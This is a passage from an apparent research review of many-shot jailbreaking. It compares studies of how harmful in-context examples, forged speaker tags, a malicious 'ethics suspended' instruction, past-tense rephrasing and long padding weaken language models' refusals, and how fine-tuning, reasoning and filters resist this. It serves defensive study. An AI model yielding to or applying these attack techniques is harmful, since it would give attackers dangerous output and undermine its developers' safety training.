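The argument from ordinary use is also limited. Suppose a product handles 100 million conversations a day, one in a million is a many-shot attack, and 40% of the attacks work. The model then behaves well in all but 40 conversations a day. If the attackers only wanted insults, the failures hardly matter, because nobody else reads them. But if even one of them wanted usable weapons instructions, the share of all conversations in which the model behaves well is the wrong thing to measure.

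User control doesn't justify following the context when no user wrote it. An agent that works for days mostly reads its own earlier steps and the results of its tools. A harmful pattern in that text could influence its next step without anyone having chosen it. Marks raised a related worry about AIs that behave well in the laboratory and are then deployed where many of their interactions are hard to monitor and involve other AIs. Belrose's answer about cutting reasoning short and returning to an earlier state still applies, but only if someone notices the problem in time.

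Belrose says in the same discussion, however, that her arguments hold as long as developers align AIs with "white-box optimization", meaning training that adjusts the network's weights directly, rather than with incentives or prompt engineering. Safety training is white-box optimisation, but many-shot jailbreaking overrides it with a prompt, which an attacker can write without access to the weights. Her case is therefore stronger if training can reduce the effect of each harmful example than if it can only raise the number of examples an attacker needs.

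## Whether training can slow the effect of harmful examples

Training can defend a model against long prompts by raising the intercept C of the many-shot curve, so an attacker needs more examples. It can also lower the exponent α or raise the floor K, so a longer prompt helps the attacker less.

In its strongest form, the weak-prior view implies that training changes only C. The coverage view implies that training will also change α or K once the training data include invented histories. Several groups have tested this, and they disagree.

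### Ordinary safety training

Anil and colleagues took snapshots of a model at several points in its supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and measured a many-shot curve for each. They used the insults task in both stages and also tested requests about deception during reinforcement learning. As training went on, the curves moved up but kept about the same slope. The harmful answer started out less likely, but further examples raised its probability about as fast as before.

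The size of the rise in the intercept could be misleading, because reinforcement learning tends to change how sharply a model concentrates its probability on its preferred wordings. A sharper model gives less probability to any fixed answer it would not have chosen, which raises the intercept even if the model is just as willing to misbehave. Anil and colleagues ran extra experiments to rule this out as the main cause.

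Raising the intercept still protects a model with a limited context window, because the attacker needs many more examples. But Anil and colleagues doubt that this defence will last, because a second jailbreak that lowers the intercept would reduce the number needed. They had already found that many-shot prompts combine well with another jailbreak.

Arora and colleagues reached a similar result by comparing Llama 3.1 8B before and after Meta's instruction tuning. They gave both versions the same kinds of question as in their main tests, with as many examples as would fit in the context window, but discarded the last tenth of each window because many models get worse there. In their Bayesian fits, the tuned model had a lower prior for the unsafe behaviours, but the posterior still saturated with enough examples. The tuned model was also generally better at learning from examples, except on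 HarmBench. Arora and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning may use too little computing power relative to pretraining to change what a model has learned about each task.

Neither result is evidence against the coverage view, because ordinary safety training presumably contains few or no invented histories. Putting the attack into the training data is a more informative test.

### Training on the attack itself

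Anil and colleagues fine-tuned a model on prompts with up to ten harmful examples, each prompt followed by a harmless reply. The training set also included harmless replies to harmless examples. They then tested the model on attacks with up to 30 examples, in which the assistant gave harmful answers to both harmful and harmless requests. The fine-tuning raised the intercept but left the exponent "largely unaffected".

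The fine-tuned model was also tested on prompts whose examples showed good behaviour. After enough training, these examples no longer made a good answer likelier, because the model had already learned to give one. Examples of bad behaviour still made a bad answer likelier as more were added, so the training had not stopped the model from learning bad behaviour from a prompt.

The reinforcement learning experiment is harder to reconcile with the coverage view, because it included the harmful histories that ordinary reinforcement learning almost never produces. Anil and colleagues started with a smaller version of Claude 2.0 that had not yet gone through reinforcement learning, and replaced the usual harmlessness prompts with many-shot attacks of up to ten examples. Because the attacks could still work on this model, it would give harmful replies, which the preference model (the network that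 scores replies) would penalise. As with supervised fine-tuning, the intercept rose, but the exponent stayed the same and K did not change significantly. Raising these prompts' share of the training mix to as much as half made no qualitative difference.

They concluded that none of these methods gave "long-term relief", though they left open that a qualitatively different kind of training might.

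The unchanged exponent is limited evidence because α is hard to estimate when the floor, K, is large. The negative log-likelihoods in these tests cover whole answers and run from roughly 250 to 330, so most of each value is probably floor. For example, one curve could have C = 130, α = 0.25 and K = 200, and another C = 91, α = 0.5 and K = 239. They agree at 1 and 30 examples and differ by at most about 2.5% in between, although one exponent is twice the other. The safest reading is that the curves stayed roughly parallel over the range that Anil and colleagues tested.

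### Training that changes what a model knows

Experiments on small networks suggest that enough training of the right kind can do more than move the prior. Arora and colleagues trained small networks on an artificial language produced by five random processes, then post-trained them to favour one process and tested how easily examples brought back the other four.

Their first method was supervised fine-tuning on text from only the favoured process. A little fine-tuning shifted the prior strongly towards that process but left the networks' knowledge of the others mostly intact, so examples could still elicit it. More fine-tuning suppressed that knowledge too, and this took more training in larger networks.

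The second method, direct preference optimisation, trains a model on pairs of texts, one preferred and one rejected. It changed what the networks had learned about all five processes and made every fitted curve less accurate, with typical errors of about 0.084, compared with about 0.069 after supervised fine-tuning. It also made the networks worse at producing text from the favoured process, which is a known fault of the method.

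Their formula for the many-shot curve shows why lost knowledge matters. In the earlier example, a harmful example had a probability of 0.9 under the harmful behaviour. The crossover came after about 102 examples, and the harmful answer's probability approached 90% as the prompt grew. If training cuts the 0.9 to 0.1, the crossover moves to about 200 examples. More importantly, the harmful answer's probability can then never exceed 10%, however long the prompt. In the power law, this raises the floor K from about 0.1 to 2.3.

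It's unclear how much this applies to real assistants. Each process in the artificial language was a separate skill that a network could lose without losing much else. The knowledge a model needs to explain how to pick a lock overlaps with what it needs to answer harmless questions about locks, so erasing it would probably do more damage to the model's other abilities.

### A fine-tuning run that flattened the curve

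Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) got a different result from Anil and colleagues with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the same tuned model whose posterior saturated in the tests by Arora and colleagues. They fine-tuned it on about 4,000 examples:

- **Attacks.** The prompts held 8 to 65 examples of the assistant insulting the user, or 8 to 49 examples of it answering harmful questions. Each ended with an appropriate reply, and training adjusted the model only towards this last reply.
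- **Ordinary conversations.** These came from two public collections and ran to as many as 40 exchanges.
- **Number sequences.** In these puzzles the model had to infer a rule from examples, which was meant to preserve its in-context learning.

Half of the attacks used Llama's real role tags. The other half put the whole invented dialogue inside a user message and marked the speakers with forged tags. This imitates an attacker facing "input sanitization", where the company hosting the model strips real tags from users' messages.

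They tested the model on prompts with 0 to 48 examples, about as many as its 8,192-token window can hold. Two of the four test sets came from the same sources as the training attacks, and the other two contained harmful questions from different sources. The table gives the slope of a straight line fitted to the logarithm of the average negative log-likelihood per token. The published figures are consistent if the slope is the change per doubling of the number of examples. A negative slope means that adding examples makes the harmful answer more likely.

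| Model and attack | Harmful questions (source in training) | Harmful questions (new source 1) | Harmful questions (new source 2) | Insults |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before fine-tuning, forged tags | −0.022 | −0.003 | −0.007 | −0.013 |
| After fine-tuning, genuine tags | −0.011 | +0.010 | +0.002 | +0.001 |
| After fine-tuning, forged tags | −0.013 | +0.003 | +0.001 | +0.005 |

Before fine-tuning, the slope for insults with genuine tags was also −0.013. For the three sets of harmful questions, the slopes were significantly steeper with genuine tags than with forged tags.

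After fine-tuning, the slope was clearly negative on only one set, where it was half as steep as for the untuned model with forged tags. On the others it was zero or positive. A positive slope means that each harmful example makes the harmful answer slightly less likely, which raising C can't produce. The model may have learned to treat a long run of bad answers as a sign of an attack. The two-behaviour Bayesian account omits a similar third explanation, that somebody invented the assistant's earlier replies.

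The replies that the model generated changed as well. With the longest prompts, the two judges rated these shares of replies as appropriate:

| Attack with genuine tags | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful questions (source in training) | 54–56% | 98% |
| Harmful questions (new source 1) | 71% | 99% |
| Harmful questions (new source 2) | 78–79% | 96% |
| Insults | 3–4% | 97–100% |

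The fine-tuned model kept most of its abilities. It learned the rule for rows of ones and zeros from examples as well as before. On MT-Bench, a test of conversation over several turns, its score fell from 7.85 to 7.73, a difference well within the noise. It also refused fewer harmless questions that sound dangerous. The clearest decline was in long, friendly conversations, where the judges directly compared replies and preferred the untuned model's in 52% to 59% of cases and the fine-tuned model's in 18% to 23%. Ackerman and Panickssery attribute this to style and expect more varied training conversations to fix it.

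A variant of the training flattened the curves much further and seemed to leave the model's other abilities intact. The main run trained the model only on the final, appropriate reply. In the variant, the researchers also trained it on the forged assistant's replies, hoping it would learn to distinguish real from forged speakers more sharply. They dropped the method because it meant training the model to give harmful answers.

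### Why the two results differ

Both groups trained models on the attack and measured the curve afterwards, but they did so in different ways.

| | Anil and colleagues | Ackerman and Panickssery |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model | Claude 2.0 family | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
| Harmful examples per training prompt | up to 10 | 8 to 65 |
| Harmful examples per test prompt | up to 30 | up to 48 |
| Likelihood measure | whole answer | average per token |
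| Fitted curve | power law with a floor | straight line on logarithmic axes |

Ackerman and Panickssery attribute their result to the forged tags. They believe that a model trained only on genuine tags doesn't generalise beyond its training set, whereas one that has seen the same pattern in many forms has to learn something about the pattern itself. This seems plausible, and it fits the finding that models often judge a speaker's role by style. But training with forged tags also flattened the curves for attacks with genuine tags. Anil and colleagues presumably had such attacks in their training data, so the benefit would have to come from variety in general.

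The length of the training prompts may matter more. Anil and colleagues tested at up to three times the length they had trained on, while Ackerman and Panickssery stayed within their trained range. A model that had learned to resist only the lengths it was trained on would seem resistant in Ackerman and Panickssery's test but not in Anil and colleagues'. But this can't be the whole explanation. If training on ten examples had taught the model to resist ten, its curve should have been flat up to ten examples and fallen after that, and Anil and colleagues don't report that pattern.

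The models also differ in size. Larger models had steeper curves on the malevolent behaviours that Anil and colleagues tested, and Ackerman and Panickssery's model was small, with 8 billion parameters. They suspect it sometimes resisted forged tags only because it failed to identify the speaker. They expect fine-tuning to show a larger advantage over stripping tags in a bigger model, but nobody knows whether a bigger model's curve would flatten as easily.

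Differences in measurement might explain some of the gap. The slope of a straight line fitted on logarithmic axes depends on both the exponent α and the floor K. For example, if C is 0.5 and α is 0.2, raising K from 0.5 to 1.5 halves the slope at one example, from −0.10 to −0.05, with the same exponent. So Ackerman and Panickssery may have raised the floor where they report a change in the exponent, although a higher floor can't turn a slope positive. A higher floor is just as good for a developer if it reflects unwillingness to comply, not just a low probability for one fixed wording. The judged replies suggest that it does reflect unwillingness.

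Meta's instruction tuning lowered the Llama model's prior but left it vulnerable to long prompts. A small amount of extra training on invented histories then flattened its curves. Whatever explains the result of Anil and colleagues, training seems able to change more than the intercept. This favours the coverage view, at least for one small model and at lengths close to those in its training.

### How little a short window proves

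Forty-eight examples are less than 1% of the nearly 6,000 that fit into a million tokens. On the one set where the slope stayed negative, Ackerman and Panickssery project that their fine-tuned model would begin to fail at around 256 examples, or about 32,000 tokens. The projection is rough, since the slope's confidence interval alone puts that point anywhere between about 240 and 480 examples. At 170 tokens per example, even 480 would take only about 82,000 tokens.

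A curve that is flat over 48 examples could also fall steeply later. In the bounded power law, the curve stays nearly flat until the number of examples reaches about n₀. If fine-tuning had moved n₀ to 1,000 and left the exponent at 0.5, the first term of the formula would drop by only 2% between 0 and 48 examples, but by 62% between 0 and 6,000.

Ackerman and Panickssery consider a late fall unlikely, because Anil and colleagues saw no change of slope as they went into the hundreds of examples. That evidence is weak, because those models had not been trained against many-shot prompts and there was no reason to expect a change at any particular length. For a model trained on up to 65 examples, there is reason to expect a change beyond that number. Ackerman and Panickssery add that fine-tuning on longer attacks might fix a late fall if one appeared. This is reasonable, but it amounts to training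 at every length that the window allows.

### More time to reason

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and developers can let them write more. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested whether longer reasoning makes these models harder to attack in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*. They used OpenAI's early reasoning models o1-mini and o1-preview, and did not train them against the attacks.

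In one set of many-shot tests, the model had to solve an arithmetic or other mathematics problem and was told to disregard the part of the prompt that the attacker controlled. The attacker filled this part with examples in which the answer was always 42, or the correct answer plus one, or seven times the correct answer. Longer attacks worked better, but for an attack of any fixed length, the success rate fell towards zero as the model spent more time reasoning. In the "times seven" version, success first rose and then fell, apparently because the model needs some reasoning to work out what the attacker wants.

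More reasoning defeats a given prompt, but a longer prompt is more effective against the same amount of reasoning. Zaremba and colleagues didn't fit an exponent, so it is unknown whether extra reasoning reduces the effect of each example or only raises the number of examples the attacker needs. The extra reasoning also uses compute in every conversation that gets it, including harmless ones.

The models were fairly resistant to harmful requests from the start, and the attack succeeded less than 5% of the time. When the researchers rephrased the requests in the past tense, which is known to make refusals less likely, success reached 25%, and more reasoning didn't clearly help. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to ambiguity, since it is often debatable whether explaining how something was once done breaks the rules. That may be right, but the defence is still weakest on the requests that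 matter most. A many-shot jailbreak also lacks the explicit instruction to ignore the attacker's text and the single correct answer that their arithmetic tests had.

They also had forty human testers attack o1-preview at five levels of reasoning time, with any method they liked. The testers succeeded at every level, but they needed an average of 11.0 attempts per successful attack at the lowest level and 22.6 at the highest, with little difference among the levels in between.

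Zaremba and colleagues list four conditions for a model to follow its safety rules under attack. The model must tell the parts of its context apart, rules must exist, and the model must know them and apply them to unfamiliar cases. They claim that reasoning helps only with applying the rules. If many-shot jailbreaking works partly because a model mistakes invented replies for its own, longer reasoning may not prevent that mistake.

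Reasoning also gives attackers a new target. OpenAI's *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025) lists among its limitations attacks that trick a model into skipping or wasting its reasoning. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (2025) found that more reasoning protected smaller open models against prompt injection (instructions hidden in the text a model reads) and attempts to extract information. But when attackers could see the reasoning, more of it made the models less robust.

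### Current models and the filters around them

Research on training progressed little between 2025 and late 2026. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) reviews how various risks change with model size, and for many-shot attacks it cites only the 2024 finding that they need fewer examples to work on larger models.

There are newer measurements of the attack itself. *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* tested GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 with up to twelve harmful examples. These are the success rates, in percent, for its text-only attack:

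| Harmful examples | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10.8 | 19.3 |
| 4 | 29.2 | 37.6 |
| 8 | 35.7 | 40.1 |
| 12 | 46.9 | 50.5 |

Models from 2026 evidently still respond to harmful examples. But the researchers had altered the text of the examples to strengthen the attack, so the figures can't be compared with those for plain many-shot prompts. With eight examples, GPT-5.4's rate rose from 34.6% at the weakest alteration setting to 51.6% at the strongest. The figures also don't show whether the newer models learn from harmful examples more slowly, because nobody outside the companies can compare those models with versions that lack the latest safety training.

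Commercial models are also hard for outsiders to evaluate because the company may filter out prompts that look like attacks, or check replies before they reach the user. An outside tester sees only whether a harmful answer comes out, so an attack success rate of zero could come from a model that has learned to disregard invented histories or from a vulnerable model with a good filter. Token probabilities would help to distinguish the two, but they are often unavailable, as they were for the commercial models that Chen and colleagues tested.

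If a host strips the genuine tags from a prompt, an attacker has to use forged ones. Ackerman and Panickssery tested Llama against attacks with forged tags before any fine-tuning and had two judges rate its replies. With the longest prompts, 99% to 100% of the replies to harmful questions were appropriate, but on insults only 27% or 46% were, depending on the judge. Stripping tags had apparently solved the problem for three of the four sets without any change to the model. However, the slopes on those three sets were still negative, so harmful answers still became likelier as the number of examples grew.

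A filter can also decide when to use another defence. In *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting*, a separate detector scores each prompt for harmfulness. Low-scoring prompts go straight to the model, and high-scoring ones may be refused outright. For prompts in between, the system adds examples of refusal before the model answers. On Qwen3-VL-8B, this cut the success rate of the text attack from 53.1% to 24.4%, while the model's average score on ordinary tasks fell from 72.1 to 71.5. Adding the refusals to every prompt gave less protection and lowered the average score further, to 70.3.

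A working filter may be enough for a company that runs its own model, but it can't protect a model whose weights are public, because anyone who downloads the model can leave the filter out. Fine-tuning changes the weights themselves, so Ackerman and Panickssery recommend their method for open models, although they acknowledge that a user can undo any safety fine-tuning with more fine-tuning. To find out whether context overrides safety training, researchers have to test the model without a filter and measure how its responses change as the number of harmful examples grows.

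### An experiment that would settle the point

The main obstacle is that the two groups changed several things at once. A decisive experiment would start from one open model with a context window of at least a million tokens and fine-tune separate copies on the same number of training prompts. The copies would differ only in the largest number of harmful examples in a training prompt (say 0, 10, 60 or 600) and in whether some of the attacks use forged tags. The copies with no harmful examples would get extra ordinary refusal training, to show what that training achieves by itself.

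Each copy would then face attacks of 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 4,096 examples, with no filter between the attack and the model. Yes/no personality questions would give the cleanest curves, and harmful requests, with judges reading the replies, would show whether those curves predict behaviour. Each copy would also have to learn a harmless rule from equally long prompts, to show that it could still learn in context. Repeating everything on a larger model from the same family would test whether the method still works as models grow.

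N is the number of harmful examples at which a copy misbehaves half of the time, and L is the length of the longest training prompt. If N is no higher than it is for the copies with extra refusal training, that would favour the weak-prior view. If N is more than the context window can hold even when L is 10, that would favour the coverage view. If N instead grows in proportion to L, developers have to lengthen the training prompts as the window grows.

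Lengthening the training prompts would take many more tokens but may still be feasible. Suppose that training always protects against ten times as many examples as each training prompt contains. Protecting a context window that holds 6,000 examples would then take training prompts of 600 examples, or about 100,000 tokens each. Four thousand such prompts would total roughly 400 million tokens, about twelve times the most that Ackerman and Panickssery's run could have used.

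Canale's measurements on a related problem suggest a way to track how much training a defence needs. He defines the burden of a safety goal as the training effort needed to reach a fixed target, and models it as a power of model size. In one reanalysis, of classifiers trained against adversarial attacks, the computing power needed to get attack success below 10% grew as the 0.6 power of model size, more slowly than the computing power needed for pretraining. In his own pilot, he planted a backdoor (a hidden trigger that sets off bad behaviour) in models of five sizes, from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. Between 128 and 256 training examples removed it when he knew the trigger, but it survived general safety training at four of the five sizes. Many-shot jailbreaking isn't a planted backdoor, but the Llama results are similar in that targeted training succeeded where general training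 had failed.

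## Whether harmful examples or sheer length does the work

Each harmful example an attacker adds also lengthens the prompt, so a many-shot curve alone can't show whether the examples or the length weakens refusals. If harmless or meaningless text of the same length weakened them as much, the Bayesian account couldn't explain it. Such text is about as likely to come before an assistant that refuses harmful requests as before one that answers them, so it should barely shift the odds between the two. The coverage view could still hold, since long prompts of any kind may be rare in safety training. But developers would then have to train on long prompts in general, not just on invented harmful histories.

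### Filling the prompt with other material

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, filled prompts with up to 128,000 tokens of various material and then asked a harmful question. They tested six open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters from the Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 families, and some smaller models. They kept only 50 questions, all of which models had refused when asked directly. They ran each test five times, with the examples in a different order each time, and used GPT-4o to judge the replies.

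These are the percentages of questions that two of the models answered. Examples are about 256 tokens long. The essays are by the programmer Paul Graham, and the nonsense is "lorem ipsum", the garbled Latin designers use as dummy text.

| Material before the question | Llama-3.1-70B, 2,000 tokens | Llama-3.1-70B, 16,000 tokens | Llama-3.1-70B, 128,000 tokens | Qwen2.5-7B, 128,000 tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
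| Harmful examples | 4 | 1 | 85 | 87 |
| Half harmful, half harmless examples | 29 | 2 | 68 | 50 |
| Harmless examples | 90 | 33 | 33 | 71 |
| Nonsense questions and answers | 61 | 14 | 76 | 10 |
| Essays | 21 | 79 | 15 | 68 |
| Nonsense text | 47 | 45 | 95 | 18 |

Kim and colleagues conclude that context length is the main factor and that the content of the examples matters little. Harmless examples often matched or beat harmful ones on the Llama models. The success rate typically peaked early, fell, and rose again near the longest prompts, whereas Anil and colleagues found that it rose steadily with length.

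The table only weakly supports the claim about length. At 128,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-70B answered from 15% to 95% of the questions, and neither extreme involved harmful text. Qwen2.5-7B was weak against the essays and strong against the nonsense, the reverse of Llama. If length alone determined the results, the rows would look alike. The early peak isn't a long-context effect either, since a single harmless example of about 256 tokens raised Llama-3.1-70B's answer rate from 3% to 83%.

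Kim and colleagues also held the length fixed and varied the number of harmful examples by using longer or shorter ones. Near 128,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-70B answered 88% of the questions after 128 long examples, 85% after 512 medium ones and 80% after 2,048 short ones. This is their best evidence that length matters more than the number of examples. At about 8,000 tokens, however, the model answered 6% after 8 long examples, 2% after 32 medium ones and 68% after 128 short ones, so either the number of examples or their brevity made a large difference at that length.

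With its safety filters off, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 14% of the questions when given no examples and 31% after 512 different harmful examples. It answered 1% after 512 copies of one harmful example and 3% after 512 copies of a harmless one. Long repetitive text made this model refuse more often.

### The malicious instruction

All the figures above come from prompts that opened with a malicious instruction, which told the model that its ethical rules were suspended and that it had to answer everything. Kim and colleagues chose this instruction because it showed the rise and fall most clearly. When they paired harmful examples with an ordinary instruction to be a helpful chatbot, most of the vulnerability disappeared. With up to 128 harmful examples, or 32,000 tokens, none of the six models answered more than 6% of the questions. With 256 examples, the highest rate was 10%.

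At 512 examples, close to the 128,000-token limit, Qwen2.5-7B jumped to 92% and Llama-3.1-70B to 78%. Qwen2.5-14B reached 22% and Qwen2.5-72B 4%, while the two smaller Llama models answered nothing.

Accumulating evidence doesn't easily produce such a jump. If the log odds grow as *n* to a power of at most 1, each doubling of the examples adds at most twice as much as the previous doubling. Llama-3.1-70B went from 6% to 4% between 128 and 256 examples, then to 78% at 512, a rise of 4.4 in log odds. The counts are small, since 4% of 50 questions is two, but the jump seems more likely to come from the model breaking down near the limit of its context window than from a gradual accumulation of evidence.

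The published results show that harmless or meaningless filler can help a malicious instruction work. They don't show that filler alone can undo a refusal, because they don't include filler with the ordinary instruction. A harmless example may strengthen the malicious instruction by showing an assistant that does what it is asked, though Kim and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

Kim and colleagues' harmful examples were also surprisingly weak. After 64 examples with the ordinary instruction, Llama-3.1-8B answered none of the questions, whereas Chen and colleagues report 63.5% for the same model and number of examples. One difference is that Kim and colleagues marked the speakers with the plain words "User:" and "Assistant:". Ackerman and Panickssery found that harmful questions and answers affected this model less with forged tags than with genuine ones. Another difference is that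 Kim and colleagues' examples came from public datasets, which may have been in the models' training data.

Kim and colleagues also mention that Meta reported better resistance to many-shot attacks in Llama 3.1 after supervised fine-tuning. If so, Llama's training included something like these attacks, which one would not assume of ordinary safety training. That could explain why harmful examples made it cautious when harmless ones didn't. Results from the pretrained version of Llama-3.1-8B fit this explanation. Before instruction tuning, harmful examples were more effective than harmless ones, as the evidence account predicts. Tuning made the model more resistant to harmful examples but more vulnerable to harmless ones.

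The judge, GPT-4o, adds some uncertainty to the results for the longest prompts. It was instructed to decide whether the model had accepted or rejected the request, so it could count a muddled reply with no refusal as a success. It was right about 96% of the time on 500 question-and-answer pairs from existing datasets, but those answers were not replies to very long prompts.

### Mixing harmful and harmless examples

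A cleaner way to separate content from length is to keep the number of harmful examples fixed and add harmless ones, in which the assistant helpfully answers an ordinary question. Dai and Patel (2026) did this in *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, testing four open models with no malicious instruction. They placed up to 128 examples in the conversation as earlier turns, then gave each model 1,404 harmful requests twice, with different examples each time. They cut each example to 2,000 characters, or very roughly 500 tokens, so the longest prompts were at most about 64,000 tokens.

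If models only learned that "the assistant complies", the mix wouldn't matter. Dai and Patel rejected this for all four models, although for GPT-OSS-20B, which rarely complied with anything harmful, the differences were small. They then fitted

log odds of complying = β₀ + β₁·ln(harmful examples + 1) + β₂·ln(harmless examples + 1)

The coefficient β₂ measures the effect of harmless examples when the number of harmful ones stays the same. The last column gives the effect the formula implies for 63 harmless examples.

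| Model | β₂ | Odds of complying after 63 harmless examples, relative to none |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.178 | 0.48 |
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.201 | 0.43 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | −0.012 (not significant) | 0.95 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +0.032 | 1.14 |

Adding harmless examples lengthened the prompt and made two of the models refuse more often. If length alone weakened refusals at these sizes, all four coefficients should be clearly positive. Kim and colleagues also tested Llama-3.1-8B and found harmless examples to be the more effective attack on it, among other models, so the malicious instruction and the prompt format probably explain much of the disagreement.

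Dai and Patel suggest that ordinary conversations strengthen the picture of a helpful and harmless assistant, much as the persona account would predict. A simpler possibility is that the harmless examples dilute the harmful ones. The harmless examples came first in the prompt, so the harmful ones stayed next to the final request, where examples had the most influence. Harmless examples placed last might have protected the models more.

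OLMo's developers release snapshots from successive stages of training, which let Dai and Patel see when a model learns the distinction. Harmless examples made OLMo more willing to answer harmful requests after supervised fine-tuning alone, but not after the later stage of direct preference optimisation. Supervised fine-tuning seems to have taught a general willingness to comply, which preference optimisation then separated from willingness to cause harm.

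The 2026 study of multimodal models, *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting*, fixed the total at eight examples and changed the harmful share. These are success rates for its text attack, in percent:

| Harmful share of eight examples | Qwen3-VL-8B | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25% | 25.8 | 12.2 | 16.5 |
| 50% | 38.5 | 28.6 | 30.1 |
| 75% | 50.3 | 34.8 | 36.1 |
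| 100% | 53.1 | 35.7 | 40.1 |

Every row has the same number of examples, so their content must account for the rise. Adding four benign examples to four harmful ones lowered Gemini 3.5's rate from 37.6% to 30.1%. The benign examples lowered the text attack's success rate on all seven models tested, by 0.6 to 8.0 percentage points. For Gemini, each harmful example raised the log odds of success by about 0.23, and each benign one lowered them by about 0.08.

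However, the benign examples in this study may not be harmless chat. The paper describes them as evidence for safe behaviour, typically refusals, so they could simply have the effect that refusals in a prompt are already known to have. Dai and Patel's ordinary questions and answers test the effect of harmless text more directly.

Variety raised the success rate too. GPT-5.4 answered 26.2% of the requests when all eight harmful examples came from one category of harm, and 41.9% when they came from eight categories. This agrees with Anil and colleagues, who found that varied examples transfer better than narrow ones. Kim and colleagues found no consistent advantage for varied topics, which they attribute to their use of public datasets.

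In the multimodal study, a curve fitted to some of the measurements predicted the remaining success rates from the number, share, strength and variety of the harmful examples, with an average error of about three percentage points. This is good support for the evidence account at short lengths, although the researchers changed the final request as well as the examples.

### Long documents

In ordinary use, a long prompt is usually a document and a question about it. *LongSafety* (Lu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) includes 1,543 such cases, with documents averaging 5,424 words, or roughly 7,000 tokens. Workers collected web pages on sensitive subjects and wrote instructions that might draw an unsafe reply, such as requests to summarise, rewrite or brainstorm. For each document, the researchers kept the instruction that seemed most likely to draw one. A judge made of three cooperating language-model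 roles then marked each reply safe or unsafe. It was 92% accurate on the researchers' test set.

Of the sixteen models, only two versions of Claude 3.5 were safe in more than 55% of cases. The models were much safer when they saw the instructions without the documents. But Lu and colleagues tried each case with a document twice, once with the instruction before the document and once with it after, and counted the case as safe only if both replies were safe. A case without a document presumably counted as safe after one safe reply. If the document had no effect and the two replies were independent, the safety rate with it would be the square of the rate without it. The last column shows that square. All figures are percentages.

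| Model | Safe without the document | Safe with the document, both times | Expected from two independent tries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.0 | 76.8 | 88 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 89.9 | 77.7 | 81 |
| GPT-4o | 73.7 | 40.4 | 54 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 44.7 | 20.1 | 20 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 76.6 | 19.1 | 59 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.2 | 13.4 | 55 |

The stricter scoring could explain all of the drop in Mixtral and most of it in Claude 3.5 Haiku, but only about a third of it in the small Llama and Qwen models. Two replies to the same case are probably similar, which would make the scoring effect smaller than the figures in the last column.

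Some of the remaining drop comes from the experiment's design. Nearly a quarter of the cases ask for a summary or a rewrite, and a model can't do much harm by rewriting a hateful text it hasn't been given. The documents were also about the sensitive subject, so adding them changed the input's content as well as its length. Lu and colleagues report that relevant documents and longer inputs each made safety worse, which suggests that both matter even at a few thousand tokens.

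*Jailbreaking in the Haystack* (2025) makes a stronger claim, that length itself is a primary cause of the loss of safety. Its attack places a harmful goal inside a long, harmless text on a related theme. For some models, however, a longer context reduced refusals without making the attack more successful. A model can lose both its habit of refusing and its ability to give a useful harmful answer, and a test that counts only refusals will record this as a jailbreak.

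Length also seems to weaken safety instructions placed at the start of a prompt. *Constitutional adapters* (2026) describes a test in which researchers padded jailbreak prompts to different lengths. In short contexts, a system message asking for safe behaviour worked about as well as the other defences, but with enough padding the model did worse than it did without the message. Defences that changed the model's activations at every token kept working. This doesn't necessarily mean that length also weakens a disposition in the weights.

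Training on long inputs appears to help. *LongSafety* (2024), a separate project from Lu and colleagues' test of the same name, produced a safety training set for long contexts. Models trained on it became safer without losing general ability, and the gains partly carried over to other tasks and lengths. The coverage view would predict this if ordinary safety training lacked long prompts of any kind.

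### Agents with padded prompts

In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) tested how context length affects agents. They used AgentHarm, a set of harmful tasks, such as making a fake video and posting it, that require several steps with simulated tools, along with harmless versions of the tasks. To make sure the models could do the tasks, they chose the easiest wording, which names the first tool to use and spells out the steps. They then added up to 200,000 tokens of padding before or after the task. The padding was random tokens, unrelated fiction, related encyclopaedia articles, or descriptions of other tasks, and contained no examples of an assistant misbehaving.

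With random tokens after the task, refusals of harmful tasks moved in different directions:

- **GPT-4.1-nano** refused about 5% without padding and about 40% with 200,000 tokens. Its score on harmless tasks fell from 80% to 40%.
- **Grok 4 Fast** refused about 80% at first and fewer as padding grew. The paper's abstract puts the rate at 200,000 tokens at about 10%, while the results section calls it "half as high", which would be about 40%. Its score on harmless tasks fell to zero.
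- **GPT-5** kept a very high refusal rate throughout, up to 150,000 tokens.
- **DeepSeek-V3.1** refused slightly less with moderate padding, and more as it neared the limit of its window. Its score on harmless tasks fell by only 10 points.

Grok's refusal rate therefore fell by at least half, on either figure, but the model could no longer do harmless tasks either. An agent that neither refuses nor completes anything isn't jailbroken in any useful sense. The change in GPT-4.1-nano is equally hard to interpret as added caution, since Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training caused some of the refusals. The model refused less at 800,000 tokens than at 200,000, while its ability had declined further.

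Padding placed after the task did more damage than padding placed before it. The researchers suggest this is because the model then has to connect its actions to instructions a long way back, which training rarely requires. Longer padding also raised the share of refusals that came only after the agent had used a tool, especially in Grok. An agent that refuses late may already have gathered information for the task.

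The study covers four models, accessed through commercial services whose own filters may have blocked some requests. Random tokens also don't resemble anything an agent processes in normal work, and none of the padding was the agent's own earlier output.

### Where each effect matters

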